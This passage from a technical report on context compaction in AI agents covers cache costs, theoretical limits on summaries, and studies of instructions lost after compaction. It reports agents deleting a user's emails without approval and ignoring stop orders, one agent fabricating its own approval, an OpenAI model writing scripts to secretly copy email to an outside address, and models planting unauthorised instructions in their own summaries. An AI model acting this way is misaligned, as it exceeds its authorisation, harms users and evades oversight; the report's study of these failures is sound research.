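With *K* = 30,000, *g* = 2,000 and *F* = 62,500, the cheapest compaction threshold (*K* + *x*) is about 81,000 tokens at a read ratio of 0.1, 102,000 at 0.05 and 131,000 at 0.025. These are all far below the 900,000 tokens at which a typical harness would compact in a million-token window. In a very long session on Fable 5.2, compacting at 900,000 tokens would cost about 13.5 cents per call, compared with 6.7 cents at the cheapest threshold.

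Cost varies little near the minimum, though. A threshold of 200,000 tokens costs only 4% more per call than the optimum, and the harness compacts every 85 calls instead of every 50. Each compaction can lose information, so a developer who cares about accuracy has good reason to set the threshold above the optimum. The formula also leaves out repeated work, which would raise the best threshold, and context rot, which would lower it.

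### Deleting text in the middle

Clearing an old tool result needs no summary, but the text after it has to be written to the cache again. Suppose the harness deletes 50,000 tokens that come before 100,000 others. At a read ratio of 0.1, writing those 100,000 tokens to the cache again on the next call costs as much as 125,000 uncached input tokens, while reading them would have cost as much as 10,000. The deletion saves the equivalent of 5,000 tokens per call, so it takes 23 calls to recover the extra 115,000. On Fable 5.2, the same deletion takes 98 calls to break even.

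If the harness deletes *D* tokens ahead of *T* others, the number of calls needed to break even is *T*/*D* times a factor that depends only on the prices: 11.5 at a read ratio of 0.1, 24 at 0.05 and 49 at 0.025. A deletion therefore saves money soonest when it removes a lot of text near the end of the context. OpenCode's rule delays the savings because it protects the newest 40,000 tokens of tool output. When it clears 25,000 tokens, at least 40,000 tokens follow them, so breaking even takes at least 18 calls at the old ratio of 0.1 and at least 78 at Fable 5.2's ratio of 0.025. OpenCode does prevent repeated small clearings by requiring each one to remove at least 20,000 tokens.

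### Pauses and expired caches

These figures apply only if the cache entry has not expired. Anthropic's standard entries last 5 minutes, and entries that last an hour cost twice the input price to write. At OpenAI, an entry on recent models lasts at least 30 minutes, each read renews it, and a 12-hour version costs 2.5 times the input price.

If the cache entry expires while the user is away, the next call has to write the whole context again. For a context of 120,000 tokens on Fable 5.2, that costs $1.20, compared with 2.4 cents to read it from cache. The one-hour lifetime prevents this during shorter breaks, but writing all 420,000 tokens of the 200-call session at the one-hour rate adds about $2.50. One expiry at 200,000 tokens costs about $2, so the longer lifetime is worth buying if the user is likely to take at least two breaks that are under an hour but long enough for the shorter-lived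 entry to expire.

Compacting before a long break is also cheaper than compacting after it. If the harness compacts the 120,000 tokens just before the break, the summary call still reads from the cache, and only 30,000 tokens need writing when the user returns. This costs about 72 cents in total, less than the $1.20 for writing the full context again. If the harness waits until the user returns, the summary call misses the cache and the total rises to $1.66, which takes about 26 further calls to recover. The best time to clear old tool results, however, is after the cache expires, because the provider has to process the remaining text anyway.

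### When cached reads dominate the bill

exe.dev calculated how soon cached reads take over in practice. In one ordinary conversation about adding a feature, which cost $12.93, they made up half of the cost by the time the context reached 27,500 tokens and 87% by the end. The company also sampled 250 conversations at random from its records and found cost curves of very different shapes. Some agents wrote a lot of code, others read a lot of it, and some conversations paid for new cache writes because the user had been away. The median call added about 285 tokens of new input and produced about 100 tokens of output. exe.dev's simulator, at the prices of Claude Opus 4.5, put the point at which cached reads dominate at 20,000 tokens.

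A short calculation with those medians gives almost the same number. With input again priced at 1 per token, each call costs 481 for writing 385 tokens to the cache and 500 for 100 tokens of output, or 981 in total before cached reads. Cached reads reach half of the bill when the average context so far, times the read ratio, equals 981. At a ratio of 0.1, this means an average of 9,810 tokens and a current length of about 19,600. The current length is 39,000 tokens at a ratio of 0.05 and 78,000 at 0.025. These figures ignore the fixed start. The 200-call session has larger steps, so its cached reads would reach half of the bill later, at about 94,000 tokens under the old ratio and at about 390,000, near the end of the session, on Fable 5.2.

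exe.dev concludes that starting a new conversation is very likely cheaper than continuing an old one, even though the agent has to gather its context again. That depends on the prices. Suppose the agent needs 30,000 tokens to get back to work after dropping a 100,000-token conversation. Writing them to the cache pays for itself after about 5 calls at the old ratio, but after about 21 on Fable 5.2, not counting the output tokens the agent spends on finding the material again.

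### An experiment on what to cache

Lumer and colleagues measured what caching saves when the developer decides which parts of the input to cache. They ran a research agent on questions from DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks written by experts in 22 fields. Each combination of model and caching mode had 40 sessions. To turn caching off from a given point, they inserted a unique identifier there, so that the text after it could not match any earlier request. For the baseline with no caching, they put the identifier at the start of the system prompt. The table shows the reduction in cost and, after the slash, the reduction in time to the first token of the reply. A negative second figure means that the first token arrived later with caching.

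| Model | Cache everything | System prompt only | Exclude tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.3% / 9.5% | 81.4% / 10.5% | 79.6% / 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.8% / 21.8% | 78.5% / 22.9% | 78.1% / 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.3% / 6.0% | 41.4% / 6.1% | 27.8% / −2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 47.8% / −8.8% | 45.9% / 30.9% | 46.8% / 28.1% |

The cost was nearly the same in all three modes for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, but speed varied more. GPT-4o took 8.8% longer to begin its reply with everything cached than with no cache, but was 30.9% faster when only the system prompt was cached. Lumer and colleagues think this is probably because the provider spends more time writing tool results to the cache than it saves on reading. They did not test this explanation directly, and no other model slowed down when everything was cached.

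The last two modes are more alike than their names suggest, because both place an identifier right after the system prompt. A cache match has to run unbroken from the start of the prompt, so a new identifier there should prevent reuse of everything after it. This may be why the two modes' results are so close for three of the four models.

Lumer and colleagues recommend caching only the stable part of the input. That suits their sessions, in which a 10,000-token system prompt was longer than the history, but it would make a long session much more expensive. If the 200-call session cached only its first 20,000 tokens, the model would process 40.2 million other tokens at full price, and the bill on Fable 5.2 would rise from $17 to about $326. For conversations with many turns, OpenAI's guide instead recommends preserving earlier messages and tool results so that later calls can reuse them.

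### How long the agent waits

Compaction also takes time, because in most harnesses the agent waits while the model writes the summary. The cache speeds up reading but not writing, so it doesn't help much. Tirmazi and colleagues put the speed of Claude Fable 5 at about 65 output tokens per second. At that rate, a 10,000-token summary takes about two and a half minutes, and the four summaries in the 200-call session add about ten minutes.

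Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, measured the delay from compaction on their own hardware with open models. They fed documents to a model one at a time, asked questions about each, and let the conversation build up until it reached the threshold for compaction. With the threshold at 16,000 tokens, the harness compacted 15 times per run, which took 51% of the total running time for gpt-oss-20B and 62% for Llama-3.1-8B. At 96,000 tokens it compacted twice, and the shares fell to 9% and 14.5%. A low threshold can therefore add a lot of running time even where it saves money.

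Cim and colleagues also found that the length of a summary depends little on the length of its input. Averaged over four models and two sets of questions, a history of 2,048 tokens produced a summary of 981 tokens (48% of the original), and a history of 98,304 tokens produced one of 3,015 (3%). Asking for a "very detailed" summary instead of a "concise" one barely changed the length. With a fixed input of 4,000 tokens, however, summaries grew from roughly 400 to 600 tokens as the request went from one sentence to three paragraphs. They suggest that models learned a typical summary length from training data that paired documents with summaries of about a page.

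If this holds for larger models, the 10,000-token summary in the calculations above is longer than a typical one, and real compactions cost less, take less time and discard more. The models had 8 to 120 billion parameters, and the material was encyclopedia text and dialogue, not code and tool output, so the figures may not apply to a product such as Claude Code. However, Anthropic's example of a summary 2–3% as long as the session fits the pattern.

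The summaries also varied when Cim and colleagues compacted the same history ten times with the same prompt. The standard deviation of summary length, depending on the model, was 20–34% of the average for 4,000-token histories and 43–172% for 96,000-token histories. Summaries of the longer histories were also less similar in content. Testing a compaction once therefore gives a developer little information about what the next one will keep.

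Their remedy is to split the history into blocks and summarise all the blocks at the same time. Each request contains the conversation up to the end of its block and marks that block as the one to summarise, so the model has the earlier context and can reuse the cache for it. The harness then joins the summaries in order. More blocks give a longer total summary, so the number of blocks controls the length, which the prompt does not. This was faster than a single call producing the same amount of summary text.

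At a provider's prices, the method would cost much more than an ordinary compaction. A history of 96,000 tokens makes 24 blocks of 4,000. If each block's summary has about 1,080 tokens, the average that Cim and colleagues measured for inputs of that size, the model writes about 26,000 tokens. For every request, it also has to process the marked block from scratch and read the earlier blocks from the cache again. On Fable 5.2 this comes to about $2, compared with 14 cents for a single 3,000-token summary. At 65 tokens per second, the agent would wait about 17 seconds instead of 46, and it would keep more than eight times as much text.

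Summarising a full 800,000-token transcript for every query, which Tirmazi and colleagues rule out as too slow, would also be expensive. At Fable 5 prices, each summary would cost $13, with $8 for reading the history and $5 for writing 100,000 tokens. At Fable 5.2 prices, reading the history from the cache costs only 16 cents, and the total falls to about $4.20. Writing the summary accounts for nearly all of that cost and nearly all of the 26-minute delay. Anthropic sells a faster mode of Fable 5.2 at twice the price, with up to 2.5 times the speed. That would cut the delay to about ten minutes at best, which is still far too long to wait before every reply.

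## What theory says a compacted context can and cannot preserve

A longer summary keeps more information but costs more. The length required depends on what the agent will need later, but the compactor must choose what to keep before the next question arrives. Tirmazi and colleagues treat this as a mathematical problem. For some kinds of question, they can calculate the minimum length of a compacted context and compare a real product with that limit.

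### Two games

Compaction can be modeled as a game against an adversary, who represents whatever the agent will need later. The adversary fixes the agent's history, which is a set of items such as error messages, variable names, decisions and instructions. The compactor shortens these items to fit a budget, and the agent must then answer a question from the shortened version alone. Each answer scores between 0 and 1, and the error is 1 minus the score.

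In the Context Selection Game, the compactor keeps some of the items and drops the rest, as in truncation. The total size of the kept items must fit the budget, and their order cannot carry information. In the Context Generation Game, the compactor can write any message that fits the budget, including words that don't appear in the history. Summarisation is the usual example. A message can also list selected items, so the best generation method never needs more space than the best selection method.

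In the average case, the history and the question come from a known probability distribution, and the error is averaged over it. In the worst case, an adversary chooses the history and question that make the error largest, but picks the question without seeing what the compactor kept. The worst case needs at least as much space, because a summary suited to typical questions may fail on a rare one.

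### Compaction as a one-way message

The main theorem connects the generation game to communication complexity, a field that counts the bits two parties must exchange to solve a problem together. Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, defines the one-way version. Alice and Bob each hold an input. Alice sends Bob a single message that depends only on her input, and Bob works out the answer from the message and his own input. The one-way communication complexity is the length of the shortest message that suffices for every pair of inputs, when Alice and Bob may share random bits and Bob may be wrong with some fixed probability.

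In the compaction problem, Alice gets the history and Bob gets the question. The theorem is that the smallest budget at which any compactor can reach a given error equals the one-way communication complexity of this problem at the same error. A compaction method consists of a rule for turning the history into a message and a rule for turning the message and a question into an answer. Alice and Bob need the same two rules, so every compaction method is also a way for them to communicate, with the same message length and the same answers, and the reverse holds too. If the method makes random choices, Alice and Bob can make the same ones with their shared random bits, so the errors still match.

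The proof does little more than match two definitions, but it lets agent designers apply decades of results to summaries. Roughgarden calls a similar link, between one-way messages and programs that process a data stream with little memory, "genius and near-trivial at the same time".

One of those results concerns the INDEX problem. Alice has a string of *n* bits and sends Bob a message without knowing which bit he will need. If she sends fewer than *n* bits, there are fewer possible messages than strings, so two different strings must produce the same message. Bob will then be wrong about one of them if he needs a bit where they differ. Roughgarden proves that even if Bob is allowed to be wrong sometimes, the message must grow in proportion to *n*.

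Suppose an agent has run 4,000 tests and the user may later ask whether any particular one passed. If passes and failures can form any pattern, a summary that always gives the right answer needs 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes. If exactly ten tests failed, about 98 bits are enough. In either case, the test log might run to tens of thousands of tokens. How far a history can be compressed therefore depends less on its length than on what will be asked about it later. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for several kinds of memory. It reports that memory compresses poorly for tasks that need exact retrieval, but well for classification and for keeping the gist of repetitive prose.

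### When a summary needs less space than a selection

Tirmazi and colleagues also prove that selection sometimes needs far more space than generation. Suppose a project has a fixed list of 1,024 modules, the history names the ones the agent has checked, and the only later question is which ones those are. Naming one module takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A generated message can use one bit per module, with 1 for "checked" and 0 for "not checked", so 1,024 bits always suffice. A selection method that never makes a mistake needs 10,240 bits. For a list of *n* items, *n* bits suffice for generation, while error-free selection needs *n* log₂ *n* bits.

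The proof is a counting argument. A selection method can keep only items that are in the history, and to avoid mistakes it must keep a different subset for each possible history. There are 2ⁿ possible histories and 2ⁿ subsets, so the method must use every subset once, including the full list. It can keep the full list only when the history contains every item, so it must keep all *n* names when the agent has checked all the modules. It can't keep nothing in that case, because an empty selection already means that the agent has checked nothing.

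This gap is a worst case. If the agent has checked only ten of the 1,024 modules, naming them takes 100 bits, and the shortest possible message takes about 78. A reader also needs the list of modules to make sense of the compact message, and the theorem leaves out the space for that list. Which other questions produce a gap, and how large it can get, is an open problem.

Selecting lines by their wording is also unreliable when later events cancel earlier ones. Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, study logs in which a service repeatedly gains and loses permission to write to a database. Only the last valid event matters, but scoring each line by its wording doesn't identify which came last. On pairs of logs that differ only in the order of the last two events, a rule that scores lines this way and keeps *b* of the *m* lines about a permission has an error of at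 least 1/2 − *b*/(*m* − 1), however capable the reader is. Keeping 4 of 41 lines gives an error of at least 40%, while keeping only the last valid event gives none.

### Set membership and the Bloom filter

Tirmazi and colleagues compared a real compactor with the theoretical limit on the question of whether a given item was in the history, because the limit for that question is well known. For example, a user might ask whether a codebase refers to a certain outdated function.

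A Bloom filter is a compact way to answer such questions. It starts as a row of bits, all set to 0. Several hash functions each turn a string into a position in the row, always the same position for the same string. To store a string, a program sets the bits at its positions to 1. To test a string, the program checks the bits at its positions. If any bit is 0, the string is definitely not in the set. If all are 1, it probably is, although other strings may have set those bits.

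A Bloom filter with a false-positive rate of *ε* needs about 1.44 log₂(1/*ε*) bits per item, however long the items are. At a 1% rate, that is 9.6 bits per item with about seven hash functions, so 15,000 items take about 18 kilobytes. Any method that never misses an item needs at least log₂(1/*ε*) bits per item in the worst case, or 12.5 kilobytes for the same 15,000 items at 1%.

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most 16.6 bits, so storing the 18-kilobyte filter in a summary would take at least 8,700 tokens. The summaries that Cim and colleagues measured for their longest histories averaged about 3,000 tokens.

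Some related questions are even harder. Suppose an agent has recorded the packages a project depends on, and the user will later supply a list of packages with known security flaws and ask whether the project uses any of them. With a Bloom filter, one false match on the user's list produces a false alarm. If the list has 10,000 entries and the overall error must stay below 1%, the false-positive rate for each entry has to be about one in a million. The filter then needs 29 bits per package, nearly as many as a 32-bit identifier. If the user had supplied the list before the compaction, the agent could have stored the answer in a single bit.

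### A test of Anthropic's compaction service

Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 URLs from a public dataset of malicious URLs into a conversation with Claude Opus 4.8. The list took up about 500,000 tokens, and Anthropic's service compacted it. In the prompt, they told the model that it would have to judge from the summary alone whether a given URL was on the list, and that it could use whatever representation would minimise mistakes. They then asked 200 questions, each in a separate request with only the summary as context. Half were about URLs on the list and half about others from the same dataset. They ran the test three times with different samples, and added a control run in which the full list stayed in the context.

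| Run | Size of summary or list (kilobits) | False positives | False negatives | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 | 4% | 97% | 50.5% |
| 2 | 13.6 | 28% | 79% | 53.5% |
| 3 | 14.8 | 48% | 63% | 55.5% |
| Control, no compaction | 7,280 | 0% | 4% | 2% |

A model that always answered "no" would have an error of 50%. With 200 questions, the error typically varies by about 3.5 percentage points by chance, so all three results are consistent with guessing. In each run, the model said "yes" a little more often to URLs that weren't on the list than to URLs that were. The control run shows that Opus 4.8 can answer such questions, which leaves compaction as the cause.

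The summaries, each about 1,800 characters long, describe the kinds of URL on the list, such as fake PayPal pages, malware files and pages about Montreal and hockey. They also include a warning that the full list is too long to keep and that many answers will be wrong. The descriptions are reasonable, but they failed because they are too general to distinguish the 15,000 URLs on the list from thousands of similar ones.

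A Bloom filter of the same size would have an error of about 32%. The theoretical minimum in the comparison is 26%, but it applies only to methods that never miss a stored item. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) derive the exact limit for methods that may miss some items, when the stored set is tiny compared with the number of possible items. Their formula gives a minimum error of about 22% at this size, with roughly twice as many false positives as misses. A nearly ideal compactor would therefore report items that were never in the history more often than it would miss items that were.

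Copying URLs into the summary would have lowered the error only from 50% to 49.9%, because 1,800 characters have room for about 29 of the 15,000 URLs at their average length. The prompt set no length limit, so the model could have written a much longer summary. But writing the 18-kilobyte filter as printable text would have taken about 24,000 characters, and the model would have had to calculate some 105,000 hash positions without running any code, so it is unsurprising that it didn't. Tirmazi and colleagues suggest giving the agent a tool that maintains such a filter outside the context.

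They present the result as a snapshot of one service, tested with one model on one dataset. Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for running AI models, already lists a newer Anthropic compaction mechanism, dated September 2026, that works with Claude Opus 5.5.

### Having the information and being able to use it

The theorem covers the number of bits in the message, not the work of writing and reading them. A lower limit on that number holds for every compactor, because no reader can recover information that is missing from the message. An upper limit guarantees only that some method can meet it, and a language model may not be able to carry out that method.

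Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, prove that this difference can be extreme. For some tasks, a message can contain everything relevant and still leave a limited reader wrong almost half the time, even though the same reader would make no mistakes with the original text. They also tested how well a smaller model could choose the next step in coding work using information from a large model. The smaller model was right 63.3% of the time with no message, 77.5% with a short message and only 29.4% with the large model's full context. The full context contained at least as much information as the short message, so a theory based only on bit counts can't explain the drop. Such a theory also leaves out context rot, so it misses one of the main benefits of compaction.

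Language models can lose information even when they have room for it. Guo and Guo had Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, keep a ledger of current permissions, limited to 256 tokens, and rewrite it after every 16 events. After 256 events its answers were no better than chance, yet the final ledgers used only 171 tokens. Just 8 of the 80 ledgers mentioned the permission in question. When shown the log one line at a time, the same model interpreted 35,743 of 35,744 lines correctly. When ordinary code used those readings to update the ledger, the model answered 80% of the questions correctly.

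The theoretical limits apply to bulk material such as long lists, logs and tables of identifiers, and few real tasks depend on exact membership in a list of 15,000 items. A summary can preserve a short instruction, such as the one-sentence rule about the database schema in the twelve-message session. When it omits one, the cause is the compactor's poor selection of what to keep.

### Later questions and second looks

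The theorem covers a single compaction, which is the most favourable case, and gives no rate at which errors build up over several.

It also assumes that nobody chooses the question after seeing the summary. In a real session the agent reads the summary before deciding what to do, so what it needs next depends partly on the summary. An adversary who could see the summary would be at least as hard to satisfy as one who couldn't, and Tirmazi and colleagues leave open how much more space the summary would need. A cooperative agent might need less space, since it can plan around the information it still has.

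Designers can also change the assumption that context is compacted before the next request is known. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression* (2024), a theoretical paper, distinguishes compressors that receive the question from those that don't. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that stores the history and selects from it only after the user's next request arrives. The selection then stays fixed while the agent works on that request, so the system still has to predict what the agent will need.

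Many agents are not limited to one message. INDEX takes a message whose length is proportional to *n* if only Alice can speak, but if Bob can first tell her which position he wants, about log₂ *n* bits are enough. For a million bits, that means 20 bits for the request and one for the reply. An agent that can reread a file can make the same kind of request. For the same reason, losing text matters less when the work is saved elsewhere. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) finds that agents depend less on the summary when their progress is stored in the environment, as edited files are, than when it exists only in the context.

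*LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (Xu, Li and Zhang, 2026) compares agents that can and cannot reload the original history after compaction. Suppose a history has *N* blocks of *k* random bits, the compacted context holds *B* bits, and the agent later has to reproduce one randomly chosen block exactly. Without access to the original, its chance of success is at most *B*/(*Nk*) + 1/*k*. With 100 blocks of 10,000 bits and room for a tenth of them, the limit is 10.01%. Keeping ten blocks unchanged gives 10%, so a summary can do at most 0.01 percentage points better. An agent that can reload the stored block always succeeds if its context has room for the instruction, a short reference to each block and the one block it needs.

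## Evidence from real sessions and a reported incident

It is hard to know how often compaction removes a user's instructions in ordinary use, or what agents do afterwards. The best-known case is an incident one user reported in February 2026.

### The inbox incident

On 23 February, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted on X that an AI agent had been deleting her email against her instructions. The agent, OpenClaw, was an open-source assistant that ran on her Mac mini and took orders by chat message. She had asked it to look through one more inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on what she called her toy inbox. She said that the real inbox was "too huge and triggered compaction", and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process (quoted in Willison, 2026).

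Yue also posted a screenshot of the chat. As Willison describes it, the agent was running terminal commands to delete emails in bulk. One, which the agent had labelled "Nuclear option", was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a later message telling the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the host.

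Accounts of the damage vary. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts it at hundreds of emails, while IBTimes UK puts it at thousands. A speaker quoted in Ahmed's (2026) *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* said Yue had lost her entire inbox. The lowest figure has the best support because the agent reported trashing and archiving hundreds of messages, though an agent's description of its own actions is weaker evidence than a log. None of these accounts says how many emails Yue recovered.

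### Yue's diagnosis

The screenshots show the deletion commands, the orders to stop and the agent's admission that it had broken the rule, but they don't show that compaction removed the rule. Yue inferred that, and the more careful accounts present it as her inference. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports the trigger as her belief, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes to her the claim that the instruction was lost. The summary the agent was working from would show whether the rule was missing, but none of the accounts quotes it. Multiple press reports add little evidence, since they all go back to the same posts.

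Her diagnosis is still plausible. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that the rule was part of the main chat, which compaction shortens. The agent had worked properly on a small inbox for weeks, and it failed on the one that overflowed the context. The keep list suggests that it still had some results of its sorting, so the summary could have recorded its progress but omitted the rule. The agent would have behaved the same way if it still had the rule in its context and disobeyed it. It later told Yue that it remembered the rule, but that proves little, because her message had just reminded it that it needed her approval.

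Another user suggested to Yue that standing instructions to be proactive might have been responsible. She replied that she had already deleted all the ones she could find, but that she might have missed something, and added, "that's the part I haven't figured out yet".

The loss of the original instruction also can't explain why the agent ignored her orders to stop, because she sent them during the deletions. According to Tom's Hardware, commenters told her that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop". None of the messages in the screenshot was just that word. If the commenters were right, sending "stop" on its own would have limited the damage whatever the summary contained.

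Afterwards the agent wrote the approval rule into its memory file, whose contents survive compaction.

### A laboratory reconstruction

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation in a setup where they could read the summaries. They call an instruction like Yue's a side constraint, meaning one that governs how the agent does a task and applies until the user withdraws it or its scope ends. Their test inbox held 460 emails, mostly from the published archive of the energy company Enron, and totalled about 157,000 tokens. The agent could list, read and delete messages, and the software did not block deletions the user hadn't approved. The user asked for suggestions covering the whole inbox and added "don't act until I tell you to".

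When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it once, using Pi's summary prompt to match the incident. The agent resumed from the summary and a short scripted message, such as "Keep going." or "Continue.", that did not authorise any deletion. Wang and colleagues took 20 sessions to the point of compaction and continued each with five different phrases, for 100 continuations. They then repeated all 100 with the rule added to the first message after compaction.

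Before compaction, no agent deleted anything. Afterwards, the agent deleted at least one email in 30 of the 100 continuations, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the rule. The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100, so the results break down as follows:

| Condition after compaction | Continuations | With at least one deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Summary dropped the rule | 75 | 28 (37%) |
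| Summary kept the rule | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| All, rule not restated | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| All, rule restated by the user | 100 | 13 (13%) |

In one failure, the summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user said "Keep going.", the agent deleted ten emails. An agent that had only that summary to go on would reasonably read the message as an order to delete.

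The comparison between 0 and 30 does not isolate the effect of compaction, because the 0 comes from an earlier stage of the job than the 30. An agent might become more willing to delete as it works through an inbox, even with its full history, and the experiment had no uncompacted sessions of equal length. Restating the rule is a better test, because the summary and the mailbox stayed the same and only the rule was added. It prevented more than half of the failures. In the 13 that remained, the agent failed even though the rule was in its context. In one, it wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while already calling the deletion tool, and eventually deleted eight emails.

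The effective sample is also smaller than 100, because each group of five continuations shares one history and one summary. The retention figure therefore amounts to 5 summaries out of 20. The zero deletion rate before compaction comes from 20 runs and is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%.

Even so, unlike Yue's posts, the reconstruction shows an agent obeying a rule, a summary omitting it and the same agent then breaking it, in a setting where anyone can check the summary. This makes her diagnosis more credible but doesn't confirm it. The rates may not apply to other agents. The same model, gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, handled the email and wrote the summaries. A stronger model might write better summaries, be more careful about deleting, or both.

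### Instructions lost in real coding sessions

Salle and colleagues studied what compaction removes from real users' sessions with an agent. They selected 44 recorded coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection, each with at least one compaction by Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 5 read each session up to the compaction and listed the constraints that the user had explicitly stated and that still applied, 269 in total. The model then received only this list and the next summary, and judged whether each constraint would still be available to an agent working from that summary.

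The summaries kept 81% of the constraints, while only a quarter survived in the inbox experiment. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the models and tasks differed and many of the coding constraints described the product. More than a third of the coding constraints were feature requirements, such as a button to add or a warning to show, and the summaries lost only 6.2% of those. They lost 35.9% of process instructions, about how the agent should work, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, which put something off limits. Yue's request to wait for approval would count as a process instruction.

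Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. A feature requirement is part of the task, and the agent can often recover it from the code it has already written. But a user's instruction to pause for review between stages, or to leave one module alone, is probably not recorded in any file.

The table's drop rates cover all the constraints of each type, while the violation counts cover only those that became relevant again after the compaction. The last row also includes types that the table doesn't list separately.

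| Type of constraint | Dropped by the summary | Violated later, if dropped | Violated later, if kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | 6.2% | None came up | 10 of 45 |
| Process instruction | 35.9% | 4 of 7 | 3 of 19 |
| Scope exclusion | 36.8% | 0 of 6 | 1 of 19 |
| All | 19% | 7 of 24 (29%) | 26 of 137 (19%) |

Agents violated dropped constraints more often than kept ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28), and Salle and colleagues do not claim that dropping a constraint caused violations. The difference is largest for process instructions. An exact test on those counts alone gives p ≈ 0.06, which is weak evidence when there were several categories to choose from. Of the 33 violations, 26 involved constraints that the summary had kept. Half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again, which may be one reason users seldom notice when constraints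 are dropped.

These counts do not measure harm, because the analysis treats all violations alike, whether a commit made in the wrong way or a ruined module.

The labels are uncertain too, because language models extracted, judged and sorted the constraints. A second judge from another company, GPT-5.6 Sol, put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%. The two judges agreed on 89% of the constraints, and both found the lowest loss rate for feature requirements, well below the rates for process instructions and scope exclusions. The judges saw only the summary, so they would count a rule as dropped even if it was in the project's main instruction file, which Claude Code restores after compaction.

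The percentages are also imprecise because the sample has only 44 sessions. The 35.9% for process instructions is 14 out of 39, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 52%. The interval would be wider if it accounted for several constraints coming from the same session. For feature requirements, the interval is about 3% to 13%, so the difference between the two types is much better supported than either percentage. The analysis also covers only one summary per constraint, and a long session may be summarized many times.

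### Faults that developers traced themselves

Users can only guess what their agent's context contained, but developers can inspect the code and logs. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes, one of which cleared old context incorrectly. Claude Code normally keeps the model's written reasoning in the history, so that later calls include the reasons for earlier edits. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic released a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. By then the cache entry would have expired, so shortening the history would make the next call cheaper.

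Because of a bug, the harness cleared the reasoning again on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The repeated clearing also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

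Anthropic did not catch the bug in code reviews, automated tests or internal use. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April. The cause is better established here than in Yue's case, but the size of the effect is not. Anthropic gives no figure for how much worse the bug made the agent's work, and a lower default for reasoning effort was also in force until 7 April. The third change, an instruction to write less, came only after the bug was fixed. Because this was a bug, the incident also provides little evidence of how often clearing does damage when it works as designed.

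An agent at OpenAI went off task after a compaction even though the summary still described its task correctly. KIberblick's *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (2026) describes OpenAI's 18 November report on the case, which involved an internal research model in training. The agent was supposed to write a document about health and fitness priorities, but it began looking for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. When it couldn't find one, it assumed that a colleague had rebuilt the environment, and it wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an outside address. OpenAI's automated monitoring caught this, and the scripts never ran. According to KIberblick, compaction appears to have been the trigger, but this isn't proven. A test that only checked whether the summary had kept the task would have missed the problem.

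Summaries can also contain instructions that no user gave. According to *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in September that some models in training had written unauthorised instructions into the summaries they would later continue from.

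## Experiments on task success after compaction

Controlled experiments compare agents on the same task with and without compaction, or with different kinds of compaction. An agent with its full history is an imperfect baseline because context rot degrades its performance.

### What keeping everything costs in accuracy

*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, July 2025) reported that 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable on longer inputs even when the task was simple. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models answering questions about documents at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median loss was 10.4 percentage points, with losses ranging from 3.2 points for GLM 4.7 to 28.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. Much of the loss came from invented answers about things the documents never mention. Llama 3.3 70B's rate of such answers rose from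 42% to 54%.

*ATLAS* (2026) tests 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to 1 million tokens. Up to 128,000 tokens, most models lose about the same number of points each time the input doubles. Beyond that, some lose only another 5 to 15 points by 1 million tokens, while others drop sharply. GLM-4.7 falls from 30.1 at 128,000 tokens to 7.0 at 256,000, and Claude Opus 4.5 loses 12 points over the same step. GLM-4.7 had the smallest loss in the document study, which compared it only up to 128,000 tokens, so a model that does well at one length may do badly at twice that length. Both studies predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which may decline less.

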